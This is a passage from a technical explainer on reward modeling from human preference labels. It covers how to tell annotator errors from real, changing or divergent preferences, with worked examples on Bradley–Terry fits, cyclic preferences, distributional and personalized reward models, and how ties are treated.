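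A developer could estimate this smaller e by repeating comparisons that an existing reward model scores as very unequal. A reversal rate of 9.5 percent on these would give an error rate of 0.05, and the 70 percent comparison would then get a difference of 0.96 instead of 1.61. The estimate is an upper limit because some of those reversals may still come from closeness. The third comparison in the table above would give an estimated error rate of almost 0.05 even without random errors.

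### Careful and careless annotators

Forward correction can use a different error rate for each label. This matters most when some annotators are much more careful than others, because a single average rate gives all their labels the same weight. On an evenly divided comparison, the information in a label is proportional to (1−2e)², where e is the annotator's error rate. That is 0.81 for an annotator who errs 5 percent of the time and 0.16 for one who errs 30 percent of the time, so a label from the first carries about five times as much information as a label from the second.

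*How Humans Help LLMs* models a careless annotator as someone who pays attention to a share η of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest, which gives an error rate of (1−η)/2. Someone who pays attention 90 percent of the time has the 5 percent error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for everyone. A few repeats can't measure one person's rate, so a developer would have to pool estimates across annotators, as described earlier.

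Some errors depend on the content, as when annotators overlook a false statement in a fluent response. If most annotators miss it, the majority label is wrong, and none of these methods will recover the right order.

### Tests on noisy preference data

In most recent tests, researchers add the noise themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of randomly selected comparisons, and describes this as a standard protocol. This lets researchers know which labels are wrong. But because the swaps are random, the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses or how close the comparison is, which favors methods that assume this.

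Tests confirm that a reward model can still rank responses well after training on very noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels judged 84.3 percent of the comparisons in a standard benchmark correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.7 percent when the researchers made half of the labels arbitrary. With two-way labels, that much noise would mean an error rate of 0.25.

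Correcting for errors that aren't there can make performance worse. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared plain DPO with two robust versions at several levels of injected noise, and plain DPO did best without injected noise.

Two studies simulated labeling errors that are more likely when two responses are closer in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry rule, and 33.6 percent of them differed from the noiseless labels. Performance followed the same general trend as with noiseless labels, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as the annotator and varied its error rate from 5 to 38 percent. A Bradley–Terry reward model did best when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were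 wrong. Above that rate, it lost more performance than a simpler classifier that predicts whether each response would win without looking at its competitor. This happened even though the simulated errors followed the logistic function that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so having the right model of the errors is evidently not enough when labels are limited.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods, including forward correction, on three datasets. They converted ratings of single responses into good or bad labels and reversed some of the training labels. Forward correction reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.083 to 0.080 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.083 on another. Their own method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, reached 0.063 and 0.057. This is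 safe in their test because they created most of the conflicts by reversing labels, but in real feedback it would also remove labels from people with unusual tastes.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much noise public datasets already contain, using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. It flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in one dataset, 39 percent in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and 48 percent in SHP, a dataset drawn from human choices. These percentages can't be read as error rates because the approach judges each response on its own, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabeled. Close calls and minority preferences may also look mislabeled.

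None of these studies measured errors by asking the same person twice, and the methods they used instead gave very different estimates. For the Anthropic data, tuning gave an error rate of 10 percent, while Cleanlab flagged 39 percent of labels. Annotators would reverse 18 percent of repeated comparisons if their real error rate were 10 percent, and 48 percent if it were 39 percent. A hundred repeated comparisons would be enough to tell which estimate is closer.

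## What should a reward model do if preferences truly vary?

If every reversal is a real change of preference, each label correctly reports what the annotator preferred at the time. But a reward model gives each response a single score, which can't represent someone who prefers response A in one session and response B in the next.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Two different datasets could match the earlier example, in which 70 percent of labels on a comparison favor A. In one, annotators disagree but never change their minds. In the other, every annotator prefers A in 70 percent of sessions and B in the rest, with each session independent of the last.

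Training a separate reward model for each annotator would help only with the first dataset, where it could predict every label. In the second, each annotator's labels split 70 to 30, so every separate model would learn the same lead of 0.85 as the shared one. A retest distinguishes the two datasets, because annotators reverse their labels only in the second.

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for choosing how to treat each comparison. If many annotators have no preference, the developer asks for more information. If few lack a preference but annotators have lasting disagreements, the developer personalizes. Otherwise, the developer treats the disagreement as noise.

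The rule can go wrong when preferences change between sessions. In the second dataset, two labels from the same session always match, so the measure of lasting disagreement is 0.84 out of 1 and the rule leads a developer to personalize. With labels from different sessions, the measure is zero and the rule leads the developer to remove noise, although no label is a mistake. The theory assumes fixed types, so it doesn't cover this case. A developer would need repeated labels both within a session and across sessions before relying on the rule.

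The rule also needs a lot of data. In the simulations, it worked reliably with a few dozen repeated pairs per comparison, a few dozen answers that allowed "no preference", and 512 ordinary labels. The mathematical guarantee would require far more data, with over 9,000 repeated pairs for one comparison under the same simulated conditions. In practice, a developer would have to apply the rule to groups of similar comparisons.

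### What a standard fit learns from a mixture

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive. This can include the annotator's identity, the instructions and the day of the week. They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, a standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is in effect a response's average probability of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of every possible comparison and a small penalty on large scores.

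This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C and D, for an average of 80 percent. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. If the developer removes C and D from the data, it scores A above B. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it below second, but the developer did not choose to favor compromises.

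Comparisons also show little about how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who need the money. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A standard fit recovers it in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to the value of every response.

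*The Sign Estimator* describes a related problem in which the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. For example, suppose 70 percent of annotators score B 1 point above A, and 30 percent score A 5 points above B. On average, A leads by 0.8 points. But an annotator with a very strong preference still contributes only one label. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, only 49 percent of labels favor A, so the fitted scores put B slightly ahead.

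More labels don't solve this, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out. The paper uses response times as an additional signal, which could help if people choose faster when they have a strong preference. But careless annotators may also choose quickly.

### An annotator with three rankings

Birnbaum's example of a person who moves among three coherent rankings is also a mixture that no set of scores fits. Suppose an annotator never makes a mistake and holds each ranking in a third of sessions:

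| Ranking in the session | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority over all sessions | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

The majority preferences among the three responses form a cycle. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one third with the other, so its average win rate is one half. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are equal. The reward model then predicts a 50 percent chance of either response winning in any comparison, although each pair splits two to one.

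If some pairs have more labels than others, the ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collected. With ten times as many labels for A against B as for each other pair, the fitted reward for A is 0.59 above B's, and C's is halfway between them. With ten times as many for B against C instead, B ranks first.

Treating the reversals as errors would make matters worse. If the rankings in different sessions are independent, a retest produces opposite labels 44 percent of the time. A developer who attributed all of these to error would estimate an error rate of one third. The correction for the true share then gives

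p = (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1.

The annotator would appear to prefer A to B every time. By the same calculation, they would also appear to prefer B to C and C to A every time, a cycle of preferences they did not hold in any session.

The contradiction is visible only if the data include all three comparisons, and a feedback dataset may contain only A against B and B against C. The corrected fit would then push A far above B and B far above C. It would predict that A almost certainly beats C, although the annotator prefers C to A in two thirds of sessions. Even without the correction, the fit gives A an 80 percent chance of beating C. Repeating comparisons within a session would prevent the false correction. This annotator never reverses a preference within a session, so the estimated error rate would be zero.

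### Why single choices hide groups of annotators

A developer cannot, in general, identify groups with different preferences from ordinary labels if each person makes only one choice between two responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

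Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal the groups. Suppose half of the annotators like detail and half like brevity, and they see a short, a medium and a long answer. If each step in length changes an annotator's score by 2 points, the choices would be:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like detail, half like brevity | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

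Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier econometrics theorem that choices among three or more options can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that people's scores are weighted sums of known features, that choices follow the logistic rule, and that the options vary enough. The options people see must also be unrelated to their tastes.

They tested this with simulated annotators who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. For the opposite personalities, models trained on choices between two options predicted preferences with 52 and 55 percent accuracy, while models trained on choices among three options reached 58 percent for both. The gain is modest, since models trained on plenty of data from annotators with known personalities reached 76 and 77 percent.

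Three-way choices still don't show whether the groups are different people. If every annotator liked detail on half of all days and brevity on the rest, the choices would be the same. A retest could tell the two cases apart. Collecting many different two-way choices from each person can also identify that person's tastes, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model.

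Repeated labeling can also show whether an even split reflects opposing preferences or indifference. In the example above, annotators with opposite tastes would reverse only about 4 percent of their choices between the short and long answers, whereas indifferent annotators would reverse half. However, repeating one comparison wouldn't show how those preferences carry over to other prompts.

### Learning a distribution of scores

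One alternative to a single score is a distribution for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One learns a mean and a variance for each response, and the other learns the probability of each of several possible scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons. In the mean-and-variance version, the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution means that people's judgments of the response vary with something the model can't observe.

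The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, in which annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The models didn't receive information about which criterion applied. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 53 percent of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on both kinds of data together, and 77 to 89 percent when they trained on each kind separately. This difference shows that the models had detected the hidden difference in instructions.

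The researchers then used the distributions to penalize disputed responses. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. In the version with several possible scores, ranking responses by the bottom 1 percent of their score distribution reduced this to 13 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Penalizing disputed responses makes sense when people disagree about harm, but it could also penalize a joke that half of users love.

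Distributions don't solve the three-ranking problem. A, B and C each come first, second and last equally often, so their true distributions are identical, and independent draws from them would give each response a 50 percent chance of winning any comparison. The mean-and-variance version can't produce circular majorities, because the response with the higher mean is always more likely to win.

A wide distribution may also come from annotators' mistakes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several annotations per comparison to estimate how much annotators disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions match human ratings better than single scores do, and that they more often have several peaks when people disagree more. But human ratings contain errors, so a model can match them well and still overstate how much preferences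 vary. A developer could measure the error rate with repeated labels and account for it when predicting labels, as in forward correction, so that the distribution covers only the remaining variation.

### Making the score depend on context

If the developer knows what makes preferences change, the reward model can take that factor as an input. In the earlier example of fatigue, 80 percent of annotators prefer A when rested and 40 percent when exhausted. A standard fit to equal numbers of labels from each state gives A a lead of 0.41. A model given the annotator's state would instead learn a lead of 1.39 for rested annotators and a deficit of 0.41 for exhausted ones. The developer could then use the rested scores for training.

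This requires a record of the context for every label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that feedback datasets usually lack direct measures of annotators' states and of what they had worked on beforehand. For the annotator with three rankings, the record would help only if it predicted which ranking applied in a given session.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives its model facts about the user. The model weighs twelve features of the two responses, three of which concern how they use those facts. It predicted strong preferences with 72.8 percent accuracy, while existing reward models given the same facts averaged 58.8 percent. The facts were evidently not enough without training on users' own judgments of how to use them. The study didn't test whether the model could follow a person whose preferences changed. It also used only 291 of the 821 judgments, all of them strong preferences, partly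 because slight preferences had been less consistent in the retest.

### Personal reward models

Personal reward models suit lasting differences between people, but each person must provide enough data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates how each annotator uses the rating scale, then adjusts a shared model's score for that person by multiplying it by a personal slope and adding a personal offset. Estimates based on few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves individual estimates toward the average, more strongly for people with less informative data.

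On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a 100-point rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy on pairs of responses stayed at 68.3 percent because, as Raj shows, multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which response scores higher. The method can therefore distinguish harsh raters from lenient ones but can't represent two people who prefer different responses.

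*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user. A language model wrote one response to meet the user's stated criteria and another to avoid them. The best general model tested reached 72 to 76 percent accuracy across three subject areas, although it didn't receive the user's profile. Five reward models fine-tuned for the task, most with personalization methods, reached 49 to 68 percent.

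These results don't show that personal models fail. The dataset has only one query per user, so the methods had little data about each person. The correct answers also come from written criteria, not from the users' choices between the responses. Human reviewers rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5) than the chosen ones (4.9 to 5.0), so a model could do better than chance without knowing anything about the user.

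*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained to judge personalized responses had a correlation of only about 0.3 with aggregated human ratings. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge.

Changes in preference limit how well even a perfect personal model can match later labels. Combining the three-day retest with an error rate taken from surveys gave e = 0.13 and a switch rate of 0.17. If these rough figures were right, a model that knew exactly each person's preferences on the first day would match only 74 percent of their labels three days later. Without changes in preference, it would match 87 percent.

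### Which preference should count?

A developer who wants one ranking from changing preferences has to choose a rule. For a single annotator, there are at least three candidates:

| Rule | Result for the three-ranking annotator | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time | A three-way tie | Labels from many sessions |
| Latest preference | The ranking in the last session | Dates, and repeats in the last session to limit errors |
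| Considered preference | Whichever ranking the annotator endorses on reflection | A review of the conflicting choices |

The order of a person's labels can help decide whether to use their average or latest preference. Someone who prefers A for five sessions and then B for five may have learned something, which is a reason to use the latest preference. Someone who alternates between A and B has the same average, but their latest preference depends only on when the study ended. A study needs more than two sessions to distinguish these patterns.

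Considered preferences are appealing when annotators have overlooked facts. But the experiments on choice blindness suggest that asking people to justify a choice may change what they prefer. Some people may also have no settled view, and forcing them to choose one of their three rankings would create the same false certainty as the error correction.

When people's preferences differ, the developer also has to decide how to weigh them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that a single language model does best by maximizing the average reward across user types, but this requires extra information about annotators. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that standard methods may not satisfy users even on average.

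Averages can also neglect small groups. Chidambaram and colleagues train a model for each group, then combine the models to limit the largest loss any group has relative to its own model. They simulated annotators from opinion polls in four countries. The worst-off group's loss was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the opposite concern about averages, that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Repeated labels can show how stable each group's preferences are, but not how much weight each group deserves.

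### Labels with no preference behind them

Some annotators have no preference, and the small study of inconsistent PRISM ratings suggests this matters for at least some kinds of content. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such labels or giving them less weight. Another option is to let annotators record a tie. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties.

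The treatment affects the scores considerably. Suppose 50 percent of annotators prefer A, 10 percent prefer B and 40 percent have no preference. If the interface forces a choice and the last group picks at random, A gets 70 percent of the labels. The options then give these results:

| Treatment of the 40 percent | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Keep their random picks | 0.85 |
| Give their picks half weight | 1.10 |
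| Record ties and fit a simple tie model | 1.10 |
| Exclude them | 1.61 |

(The tie model here gives A a probability of σ(Δ − t) and B a probability of σ(−Δ − t), where t controls how common ties are. Half weight gives the same result only by coincidence.)

If annotators with no preference are excluded, the reward model learns only what the others prefer. If they all prefer A to B, the gap between the fitted scores can grow without limit, even if most annotators had no preference. Recording ties is therefore often better than excluding those labels. For example, when annotators find two greetings equally suitable, a model trained on ties learns to score them about equally, while a model trained without those labels could give them very different scores.

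An annotator who reports no preference may find the responses equally good or may be unable to judge them. For example, they may not know which of two medical answers is correct. Saravanan and colleagues group ties, refusals and responses that people can't compare into one category, and say that telling them apart requires more detailed answers from annotators. A labeling form could offer "about equal" and "I can't judge" as separate options, with only the first counted as a tie.

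Downweighting has a different problem, which is identifying the labels that should count less. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's labels in the loss by the annotator's consistency, and they interpret self-agreement near 50 percent over time as a sign of non-attitudes. The annotator with three rankings would agree with their own earlier labels only 56 percent of the time, despite having a clear preference in every session. Repeats within each session would keep this annotator from being mistaken for someone without a preference, because those labels would agree perfectly. A single weight per annotator is also crude when the same person has no preference about greetings but firm views on politics.

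### Should developers check validity first?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Real disagreement may call for personalizing the model, but personalizing it to an annotator's random answers would only reproduce them. An unstable judgment may call for a better question, and a confusing interface may call for a redesign.

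One reply is that richer noise models already handle these problems, since they can estimate each annotator's reliability, each comparison's difficulty and the share of people with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but object that treating everything as noise hides the difference between a label with no information and one that is informative only for a particular wording of the question. They also point out that inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings was associated with more lenient judgments, a directional pattern that standard noise models don't assume.

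The two positions differ less than they seem to. A statistical model with a separate class for people with no preference can check validity during aggregation, but it still needs data that separates the classes. As shown earlier, a fixed preference with errors and a preference that changes at random can produce identical labels, and adding parameters doesn't make them distinguishable. Repeated labels, a "no preference" option and a review of the content add information the model would otherwise lack. There is a strong case for collecting it, even if the validity check doesn't have to be a separate first step.

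A more serious objection to filtering out inconsistent annotators is that it can exclude some views. In PluriHarms, it would leave a stricter group of annotators. Permissive annotators may be less consistent because they find these judgments harder or weigh more considerations against each other, in which case the filter would remove their opinions along with their errors.

Repeated comparisons can let a developer keep those opinions. Suppose the less consistent annotators have an error rate of 0.20 and choose A in 38 percent of their labels. The usual correction estimates the true share for A as (0.38 − 0.20)/0.60, or 30 percent. The developer can include that estimate in the total instead of discarding the group. This works only if the reversals within a session are errors. If a group answered entirely at random, its preferences could not be recovered.

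Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves the resulting reward model. A fair test would have to measure accuracy separately for the people whose labels the filter removes. If the test used only the remaining annotators' labels, filtering could appear to help simply because the excluded people's disagreement was not counted.
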